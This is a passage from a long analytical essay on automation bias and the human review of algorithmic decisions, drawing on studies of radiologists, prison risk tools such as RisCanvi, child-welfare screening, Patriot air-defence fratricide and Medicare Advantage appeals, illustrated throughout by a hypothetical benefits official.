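| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made little difference when the system's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misclassified over half the images. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

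The gap between the two columns may overstate the effect of the suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI, so it is unclear how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misread anyway. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists more likely to trust the system. But the system was wrong on 30% of the later images, which gave them many chances to become suspicious.

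### The 3.2% figure from Catalonia

Outside the laboratory, the evidence that reviewers defer to a system is usually how rarely they override it. One widely quoted figure concerns RisCanvi, a tool that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Prisons apply it to everyone who enters and update the result every six months (El País, 2021). It supplies part of the report that a prison team prepares to support decisions about an inmate.

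Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, cite press reporting by Saura and Aragó that officials disagree with RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. By contrast, they note that only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. Officials probably don't know this, because they don't see the figure when they use the tool. Agudo and colleagues interpret the low rate of disagreement as a sign of excessive compliance.

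That may be right, but the two figures don't establish it. Suppose RisCanvi rates 100 prisoners as high risk and 18 of them reoffend. An official who lowered all 100 ratings would be right about 82 prisoners and wrong about the 18 who reoffended. To improve on the tool, she would have to know which 82 ratings to lower. An 18% reoffending rate may also be high compared with the rate for other prisoners. El Periódico (2021) reports that 4.6% of those considered low risk reoffended. If both figures describe the same period, the high-risk group was about four times as likely to reoffend as the low-risk group.

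El Periódico also reports that the tool wrongly predicted reoffending for 42.7% of the prisoners who did not reoffend. If officials changed only 3.2% of ratings, they can't have corrected many of these errors. But nobody knew at the time who would reoffend, so it is unclear how many a careful official could have corrected.

The 3.2% also leaves out how officials affect a rating before they confirm it. According to El País, they supply the data that RisCanvi scores. An official who thinks a prisoner is dangerous may record his behaviour more severely, get the rating she expected and have no need to override it. She can also accept a "high risk" rating and still support a prisoner's request for leave, because the rating doesn't determine whether leave is granted.

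The official audit, *Auditoria algorisme RisCanvi informe final*, recommends that experts review the cut-off points between the tool's risk levels instead of leaving the choice to an algorithm. If the prison service lowered the cut-off for "high risk", officials might disagree with the tool more often without becoming any more careful.

The rate does not cover prisoners without a current rating. Between 2017 and 2022, 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons, and 79% of them had no valid assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Ara also reported a plan to update the algorithm in 2025, so figures from 2021 may not describe the tool officials use today.

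Martínez Cristóbal conducted a qualitative study of RisCanvi and VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of gender-based violence, using legal sources, technical evaluations and institutional documents. He argues that officials set aside their own judgment because of automation bias and because their institutions press them to be cautious. His sources can show why an official might prefer not to disagree with a tool, but not how many officials would have decided differently without it.

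### Reviewers who disagree

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool to score calls about suspected child abuse or neglect, and a screener decides whether the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Green cites this evaluation in his otherwise pessimistic survey.

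The screeners changed their behaviour after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The result shows that people in an ordinary office can tell some bad outputs from good ones, but it covers only one kind of error. A score based on corrupted facts may look odd to someone who knows the family's history. But if the tool gives too much weight to some fact about poor families, the affected scores are consistent with one another, so none looks odd. The cleaner's double wage report is an error of the first kind, so an official who sees his payslip may notice it.

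Judges often disagree with risk tools. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode 18% of recommendations, more than five times the rate reported for RisCanvi. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that high override rates help to explain why such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges have some grounds for disagreeing, since they may know things that a tool does not record, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, and the tools are imperfect. One review of six bail tools found that, given one defendant who goes on to commit misconduct and one who does not, the tools score the first as riskier 64–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But judges may also rely on misleading impressions, such as a sense that a defendant looks shifty, and most of the judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm.

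Reviewers can also disagree with the system selectively. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people were more likely to follow an algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. A reviewer who does this may have an ordinary override rate, but her overrides protect some people more than others.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports tests in the Netherlands of selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. An experiment with 904 people found this tendency for a stereotype about an ethnic group, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert. The researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the pattern. They suggest that the civil servants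 had been made more alert by a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in pursuing parents over childcare benefits.

They found no automation bias in any of their three experiments, but they tested for something narrower than Skitka did, namely whether people follow an algorithm more than equivalent advice from a human expert. People who defer equally to both would show no automation bias on this test, yet could still approve many wrong recommendations.

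In a larger experiment, however, human oversight did not prevent an AI system's discrimination (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, led by Alexia Gaudeul, asked about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, though participants' own prejudices still affected them.

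In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. They had also been asked to notice discrimination, which single cases may not reveal. A loan officer who sees the system reject one woman with a modest income has no reason to object unless she also sees that it approved forty men with the same income.

### Why the screeners noticed and the students did not

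No single experiment has compared all these settings, so any explanation of the differences is partly guesswork. Gaube and colleagues offer a reasonable starting point, arguing that a reviewer's success at catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how well she can identify them, and what she can do about them.

Independent evidence seems to help mainly when the reviewer already has it in mind. Skitka's students had fully accurate gauges but didn't look at them. The Allegheny screeners handled the referral itself and could look up the family's records, so they could hardly avoid learning something about the case. Independent evidence would probably help the benefits official more if she had just spoken to the cleaner by phone than if she had to open a second window to see the wage records.

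Competing work draws reviewers' attention away from checking, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts. But reviewers with little time per case do not always defer to the system. The bail judges held short hearings and still often disagreed with it. A hurried person can follow her own first impression as easily as the system's recommendation.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes how people review a language model's work under time pressure. In four workshops, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check the grades that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given 82 test answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for points the model had awarded wrongly, concentrated on borderline cases, or picked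 answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Picking the easy answers makes the work more bearable but may miss errors in the others. The workshops were meant to find out what reviewers need from an interface, and did not measure how many errors each strategy would catch.

Rare errors are easier to miss. In a 2005 study, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same holds for benefit files, an agency that improves its software will also make its officials worse at catching the errors that remain. But rarity can't fully explain why reviewers miss errors, because Dratsch's radiologists did badly even when almost a third of the suggestions were wrong.

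Feedback and information about the system's record may help reviewers judge when to disagree. In an experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them a computer's prediction and told them that the program was right 68% of the time. Few changed their answers. Knowing the error rate may have made them cautious about relying on the program, but they had also already committed to an answer. RisCanvi's users see no such figure, and a prison official may wait years to learn whether a prisoner reoffended.

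Finally, disagreeing with the system can get a reviewer into trouble. A prison official who lowers a "high risk" rating may have to explain herself if the prisoner attacks someone, but nobody is likely to ask why she kept a harmless man's rating high. In Poland, some managers forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny. This risk does not always deter people. The Allegheny screeners overrode faulty scores even when they had to ask a supervisor. But asking a supervisor who expects such requests is different from defying a manager, and the supervisor's reaction may matter more than the rule requiring approval.

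### Warnings and training

Telling people to be careful has not worked well. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could verify the monitor's instructions and another that they had to. A third group also heard that people tend to rely too much on such systems, and learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's improvement was statistically reliable, and its members still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

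None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the monitor was silent. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor adding a second crew member affected either kind of error. An agency that responds to a scandal by requiring two signatures may therefore not get twice as much checking.

A randomised trial from 2025 suggests that training does not solve the problem with language models either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The average includes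 the three cases with sound advice, so the errors probably lowered scores on the other three by more than 12 points. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether training made the doctors less vulnerable to the errors.

### Planted errors

The agency could give the official more errors to find instead of warning her about them. Besides testing her on a practice batch before launch, it could add invented files with double wage reports to her daily queue. It could tell her in general terms that it does this, and remove the files before they affect any payment. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

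Planted files would let the agency measure how often the official catches errors, which it can't do with ordinary files, because it would know the right answer to every planted one. If she caught 12 of 20, her true success rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. If she caught 60 of 100, the range would narrow to about 50–70%. At five planted files a week, the agency would reach 100 in 20 weeks, and it could see whether she was getting worse as the year went on.

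Planted errors might also improve a reviewer's performance. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed. But short bursts of practice, with frequent targets and immediate feedback on each answer, helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again and the feedback stopped.

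But the people who missed rare targets could still see them. They had become less willing to report them, and the practice made them more willing. The benefits official would therefore catch more wrongful stops but also reverse more correct ones, so the agency would have to check both for wrongful stops she missed and for correct ones she reversed. The agency would also need to plant many kinds of error, because an official who has learned to look for duplicate wages may become very good at finding them but no better at finding anything else, and a filter could find duplicate wages without her.

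### Accountable for what?

Experiments on whether accountability makes people more careful with automation, as Rahwan would expect, have had mixed results. Pilots did not perform significantly better when Mosier and colleagues told them they would be held accountable. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people more careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. If the second explanation is right, an employer would do better to recruit careful people than to tell its existing staff that they will be held accountable.

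Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). The students made fewer of both kinds of error when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

An employer therefore has to consider what it holds its reviewers accountable for. The benefits manager who requires written reasons for rejecting the system's recommendation to stop someone's benefits, but never for accepting it, makes the official accountable only for disagreeing, so she can avoid giving reasons by approving everything. The manager could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of both kinds of decision and judge her on whether the reasons were good. With the right sample size, this would take the same amount of writing, and approving everything would no longer exempt her from giving reasons.

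### Explanations that are cheap to check

Explaining a recommendation ought to help reviewers spot mistakes, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer look well considered. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

Explanations can reduce overreliance on an AI system when they make checking its answer easier than working out the answer from scratch. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) showed this with mazes that people solved with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check against it. When the maze was easy, explanations saved little effort and made little difference.

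The benefits software might show the official a message that the cleaner's earnings exceed the limit "based on employer-reported income for the period". This is accurate but gives the official nothing to check. If the software instead showed the two wage entries side by side, with the employer's name, the month and the amount, the official would see within a few seconds that they were identical.

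### Fewer files

Most of these measures take time, and the official has forty seconds per file, or about two and a quarter hours for 200 files. If she spent the same time on 20 files, she would have 6 minutes and 40 seconds for each, enough to open the wage records and perhaps phone an employer. Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted to understand their task clearly, see how the AI reached its results, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other reviewers. An official who investigates 20 doubtful cases and discusses them with a colleague is more likely to get these than one who clicks through 200.

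The other 180 stops would then take effect without anyone reading them, so it would matter a great deal how the agency chose the 20. If the software picked the cases in which it was least confident, it would probably leave out the cleaner, because his recorded earnings are far above the limit. A rule that selected claimants whose recorded wages had suddenly doubled would include him. The agency should also add a few files at random, because it can write such rules only for errors it has already thought of.

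## How the timing of review changes decisions

Even with almost seven minutes for a file, an official who sees the software's recommendation first reads the cleaner's payslip already believing that he earns too much. If she sees the payslip first, she can form her own view and then compare it with the software's. The agency can easily change the order, and several research teams have tested whether doing so helps reviewers catch errors.

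Anchoring is the reason to expect the timing of review to change decisions. People who see a figure or verdict early tend to start from it and adjust too little. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved on average about halfway from their own assessment to an AI system's, whether the advice improved their assessment or made it worse. The effect seemed to be stronger under time pressure.

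A summary can work as an anchor too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary of a product's reviews and some of the reviews. The summary had more influence on those who saw it first, and people often underestimated its effect on them. Choosing a dog leash is very different from deciding whether to stop someone's income, but a benefits screen that opens with a summary uses the same order.

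### Judging a defendant before and after the AI

Agudo and colleagues modelled two experiments on RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, which has one button for officials to confirm its rating and another to modify it. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three defendants, one accused of homicide, one of threats and one of trespassing. They read seven witness statements about each defendant. The statements for a given defendant all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A supposed AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

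Half the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave a judgment of their own with the rating out of sight. The other half did the same two steps in reverse. Anyone who gave a judgment or modified a rating could choose high, medium or low. These are the results for the third case, where the AI was wrong:

| | AI first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
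|---|---|---|
| Correct in their own judgment | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating were right nearly twice as often as people who had, but this advantage shrank once they saw it. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before seeing the rating and only 32 were right afterward. The remaining difference between the two groups, 43% against 34%, could easily be due to chance.

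Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating outright. Many more settled on "medium". Judging from the counts, 35 people did so in the group that saw the AI first and 32 in the other. A benefits official has no middle option, because a payment either stops or continues, so we can't tell from the experiment what she would decide if the software made her doubt herself.

The AI's rating also improved people's judgments when it was correct. In the two cases where it was, 63.2% of those who saw the rating first got both judgments right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it.

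The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and a finer scale, from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high). Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous statements, so that the right answer was obvious, and made the AI wrong in three cases. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had already seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not seen it. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 71 for those who had seen the rating and 80 for those who had not. Seeing the wrong rating before judging thus moved people about ten points toward it, even in these easy cases.

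The advantage again disappeared at the step with the two buttons. Among those who saw the AI's ratings first, 29.5% got all three of these cases right, compared with 31.3% of those who judged first. The shares who accepted at least one wrong rating were 24.2% and 21.1%, respectively. The benefit of seeing correct ratings first, which was large in the first experiment, was no longer statistically reliable.

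A benefits agency that made its official write down a decision before seeing the recommendation might therefore get a good record of her unaided judgment without changing her final decisions much. The record would still be useful, because if she wrote "continue" for the cleaner and then stopped his payments, somebody could ask her why.

### An answer, a click or a pause

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, got a better result using the same idea, though not that idea alone. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements but failed to recognise the right ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

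On meals the AI got wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. That fell to 8% for people who got an immediate suggestion with an explanation, and to 27% for people who faced one of the three obstacles. The obstacles therefore prevented about half of the drop in accuracy. They did not reduce accuracy across all the meals, which was 57% with them and 56% with immediate suggestions.

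These figures combine the results for all three obstacles, and the researchers found no significant difference between the obstacles. Answering first may have helped only because it gave people time to form their own idea, which a 30-second wait would also do. An agency could test the wait before redesigning its forms.

An organization shouldn't choose between screen designs by asking its staff which they prefer, because people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong.

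### Radiologists who would not budge

Experts may react differently from paid participants looking at photographs of meals. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight saw them only after recording provisional diagnoses, which they could then revise.

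A red triangle marked every finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. The AI gave almost the same probability to findings just above and just below that line, so comparing them gives an estimate of the triangle's effect. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start identified 48% of the findings just above the line and 20% of those just below, a gap of 28 percentage points. Radiologists who made their own judgments first identified 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. This second group changed so few diagnoses after seeing the triangles that most of its gap probably came from the X-rays. The extra 13 points in the first group therefore look like anchoring. The effect was minimal for findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists put more effort into those.

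The eight who judged first revised 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. When they had disagreed with the AI, they changed their diagnosis to agree with it about 5% of the time. They were also less likely than the other group to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion in such cases.

The AI was right on 94% of the findings, and the radiologists on 90–91%. On findings where experts normally agree, radiologists who judged first did better when the AI was wrong (66% correct against 62%) and worse when it was right (94% against 96%). Because the AI was usually right, the second difference affected many more diagnoses. With only 19 radiologists, differences this small are uncertain, but the results don't suggest that judging first made the group more accurate overall.

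Making a provisional decision did not take longer, either. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. An agency that expects provisional decisions to double its official's workload may be wrong, at least if the official already reads the evidence.

### The right number of switches

A reviewer can follow an AI system too often or on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these two errors by comparing three scores: the best score anyone could get by combining the person's judgment and the AI's, the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did, and the person's actual score. The drop from the first to the second is reliance loss, and the drop from the second to the third is discrimination loss.

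The official in the earlier example disagreed with the software about 80 files. She switched to its answer on all 50 files where it was right and on 24 of the 30 where she was right, so 56 of her 80 final decisions were correct. Nobody who switched 74 times could have done better, so all 24 of her errors are reliance loss.

Suppose the agency now makes her judge first, and she switches only 50 times, which is the ideal number. If she picks those 50 files no better than chance, about 31 of the switches will be right, and she will be right on about 11 of the 30 files where she keeps her own judgment. Her score falls to about 42 because her discrimination loss is now larger than the reliance loss she eliminated.

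The example is extreme, but the paper found a mild version of the same pattern when it reanalysed an earlier experiment, also led by Fogliato, in which people recruited online predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. When participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, their reliance on the AI came closer to the ideal level, but their discrimination loss rose slightly. Judging first can make people more sceptical of the AI without helping them recognise which of its predictions to doubt.

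Whether the agency should mind depends on the kinds of error involved. In the example, the official's wrongful stops fall from 24 to about 19, but she also makes about 19 more overpayments. A claimant might well prefer the new arrangement, while the finance department might prefer the old one.

### A second opinion that has heard the first

Agudo and colleagues suggest having a person decide first, then using the AI to check for mistakes, and having a third party settle disagreements. This works only if the AI's assessment is independent of the person's decision.

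In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% on average with conventional resources alone, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most.

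The system had instructions to analyse each case independently, but it could see the doctor's answers when the doctor went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. In simulations with eight models, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also found that a clinician's stated reasoning could make a model's advice better or worse. When the doctor goes first, the AI's agreement may therefore repeat the doctor's view rather than independently confirm it.

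The benefits software avoids this problem if it calculates its recommendation from the records before the official types anything, but a chat assistant that comments on her notes does not.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed over to the other. This evidence from medicine does not favour strict turn-taking in general.

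### Evidence without a verdict

Another option is never to show the official a recommendation. The software can show her instead how strongly each fact counts for or against each possible answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, did this with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact | answer is true) / P(fact | answer is false) ]

A weight is positive if the evidence supports the answer and negative if it counts against it. For example, among claimants whose recorded wages exceed the limit, two identical wage entries might appear in 2% of the files of people who really earn too much and in 40% of the files of people who don't. The identical entries would then have a weight of log₁₀ (0.02 / 0.40), or about –1.3, for the answer "earns too much". On the cleaner's file, the official would see the high recorded income counting towards a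 stop and the identical entries counting against it.

Le and colleagues asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high. People who saw the evidence for all three answers made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation with its evidence, and they followed the AI's wrong predictions less often. They had to infer what the AI predicted, and they also rejected slightly more of its correct predictions. Showing the evidence for every answer helps only with facts that someone has set up the software to use.

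### One minute to decide

Once the official has seen the recommendation, her options depend on how long she has before it takes effect. If the veto window is short, she must either leave some files unread or skim them all.

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, shows what happens when people have only a minute to review a decision. Its software tracks and classifies objects in the sky, and the system can fire automatically or leave the launch to its crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

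A British board of inquiry examined the first case. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

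This was technically approval review, since the crew launched the missile. But they believed a weapon was heading for their own radar, so doing nothing seemed the most dangerous choice. Requiring human consent gives little protection when the person thinks refusing may kill her.

The second case seems to have been closer to a veto. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts that an officer gave an order to ready the launchers but no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, and it fired.

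The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. Its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005) found that the system's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. That approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software misidentified one sortie in a thousand as a missile, crews would get about 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times out of five.

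The task force wanted more operator involvement and control, along with changes to software, displays and training. It also criticised the identification equipment and the poor exchange of information between units. More time would not have helped a crew much if they had no way to learn anything new. Likewise, an extra day does little for the benefits official if she spends it rereading the same summary, though it helps a good deal if the cleaner's employer answers the phone.

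### One denial in a hundred

Review after the fact leaves the first decision to the software, and for most people that decision is final. To appeal, a cleaner whose payments have stopped has to notice, work out why, find the form and send it before the deadline. Even if he wins, he may already have lost his flat.

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans. *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns About Service and Payment Denials* (2018), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that patients and health-care providers appealed against about 1% of the insurers' denials between 2014 and 2016. The insurers reversed 75% of the denials appealed to them. These figures cover all denials, whether a person or a computer made them.

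The 75% reversal rate applies only to denials that were appealed. If 1% of denials are appealed, 10,000 denials lead to 100 appeals and 75 reversals. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.75%, if the 9,900 unappealed denials were all correct, to 99.75%, if they were all mistaken.

People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. A patient with a strong case, a large bill and a helpful doctor has more reason to appeal than someone who suspects that the insurer was right. But some people with the best cases are too ill or confused to appeal. Appeals also bring new documents, so an insurer may reverse a decision that was reasonable on the evidence it first had.

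Only a sample of all denials can show how often they are wrong, and the inspector general later took one. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports on a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Of the refusals to approve treatment in advance, 13% were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Of the refusals to pay for treatment already given, 18% were for claims the insurers should have paid. The years and insurers differ from those in the first report, but both rates are far below 75%.

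These error rates are also far higher than the share of denials reversed on appeal. If 13% of 10,000 denials were wrong, that would be 1,300 mistakes. If patients appealed 1% of the denials and won 75% of those appeals, the 75 reversals would correct at most one mistake in 17. An insurer could cite the 75% reversal rate as proof that its appeals work, or the 1% appeal rate as proof that its customers are satisfied, but both claims would be misleading.

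An agency can use the few appeals it receives to correct other cases. If the cleaner wins because his employer reported his wages twice, the agency can search for every other payment that was stopped after a double report and restore those too, even for people who never appealed.

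## Who feels responsible and who is blamed

After the cleaner wins his appeal, the official may feel guilty about the month he lost, or she may feel that the software took his money and she only clicked a button. Her director will also judge how much she is to blame, and so will a jury if he sues. Rahwan hopes that a reviewer will take care because she has something to lose, and that depends partly on how she feels about her role. Critics of weak review worry more about how outsiders judge her. Researchers have compared both kinds of judgment with the influence that people in her position actually have.

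### One button left

In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues asked 274 people recruited online to oversee a delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flight videos in which the drone got into trouble, for instance because of bad weather. For each video, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions shown on the screen or reject them all. Some participants could choose any of the six. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The right action was available in every round except the last, where every action led to a crash.

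Participants then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash. Those with a single action felt less responsible than any other group, and felt they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups with two and six actions. People with one action decided fastest and most accurately, while those with two did no better than those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The paper's summary reports no difference in ratings of the AI's responsibility either, but its results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

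These results suggest that people can lose most of their options and still feel responsible, as long as they have some choice left. Participants with only one action could also reject it, but that would not have saved the drone, and participants across all the groups rejected all the actions they were offered less than 2% of the time. A benefits official would be in much the same position if she could only stop a payment or send the file back to software that would return it unchanged the next day.

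A designer could exploit this threshold by adding a second option that no sensible person would choose. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. For example, the agency might let its official choose between stopping the cleaner's payments and stopping them while also demanding repayment. She might feel she had made a decision, even though neither option would help the cleaner.

Participants' feelings of responsibility poorly reflected their control over the last crash, which nobody could have prevented. But people with several actions had probably crashed drones in earlier rounds through their own mistakes and may have been thinking of those crashes, which could explain part of the difference between the groups.

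The drones were also not real, and most participants presumably knew little about flying them. A paid overseer might feel responsible for an injury even if she had only one button, or stop feeling responsible after months of routine approvals. Nobody rated the organisation using the drone, so the experiment can't show whether people who felt less responsible would have blamed the organisation instead.

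### What the inspectors thought they had added

*Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes a mechanism called diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task unconsciously leave responsibility to their co-workers. This can also happen when they share a task with a machine. But a person who works with a good system may feel less responsible because she actually contributes less.

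Douer and Meyer, who developed the entropy measure of a human's share in decisions, also asked the students who acted as quality inspectors how much they thought they had contributed. The students rated statements about, for example, whether they had relied more on the system than on their own ability. In a second experiment, 30 other students did the harder version of the task. One of the two systems they used was set to let almost no defective items through, so it raised an alarm for about 80% of items, and only half of the flagged items were defective.

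| Students' task | System | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Less accurate | 77% | 4.3 |
| Harder | More accurate | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Less accurate | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | More accurate | 60% | 3.9 |
| Harder (second experiment) | More accurate | 43% | 2.3 |
| Harder (second experiment) | More accurate, but with many false alarms | 85% | 4.2 |

The more the students contributed by the measured share, the more they felt they had contributed (a correlation of 0.94, though across only six group averages). They were worse at judging how much they should contribute, since those doing the harder task took far too large a share when they worked with the more accurate system.

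Their feelings also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they actually contributed. A benefits official who keeps hearing that her software is excellent may therefore feel that she adds little, even if she often overrules it.

People who feel they contributed little to a decision may still feel responsible for it. The students who rated their own contribution at 2.5 gave an average of 4.3 to the statement that a human using the system "remains responsible" for the classification. The two ratings aren't directly comparable, but a person can consistently believe that the software contributes most to the classification and that checking it is still their job.

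### A tank of spoiled milk

Outsiders seem to find it harder than users to see how much a system contributes. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), a second student sat behind each of 30 student inspectors and watched. The inspectors rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the less accurate system and 2.5 with the more accurate one. The observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, so they noticed the drop but underestimated it. The inspectors were also biased, because they rated the less accurate system as worse at the task than themselves when it was exactly as good.

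A cheese factory in Israel shows what an observer's bias might mean for an employee. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studied operators there who start cleaning a milk tank when a sensor reports that it is empty. About one alert in 4,000 is false. If an operator acts on a false alert, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking inside the tank first takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production. Operators think their memory of whether a tank is empty is right nine times out of ten. Even so, false alerts are so rare that an alert an operator believes is false is still 99.8% likely to be true. The cheapest policy is to obey every alert, and under that policy the operator's calculated share of responsibility is 0.

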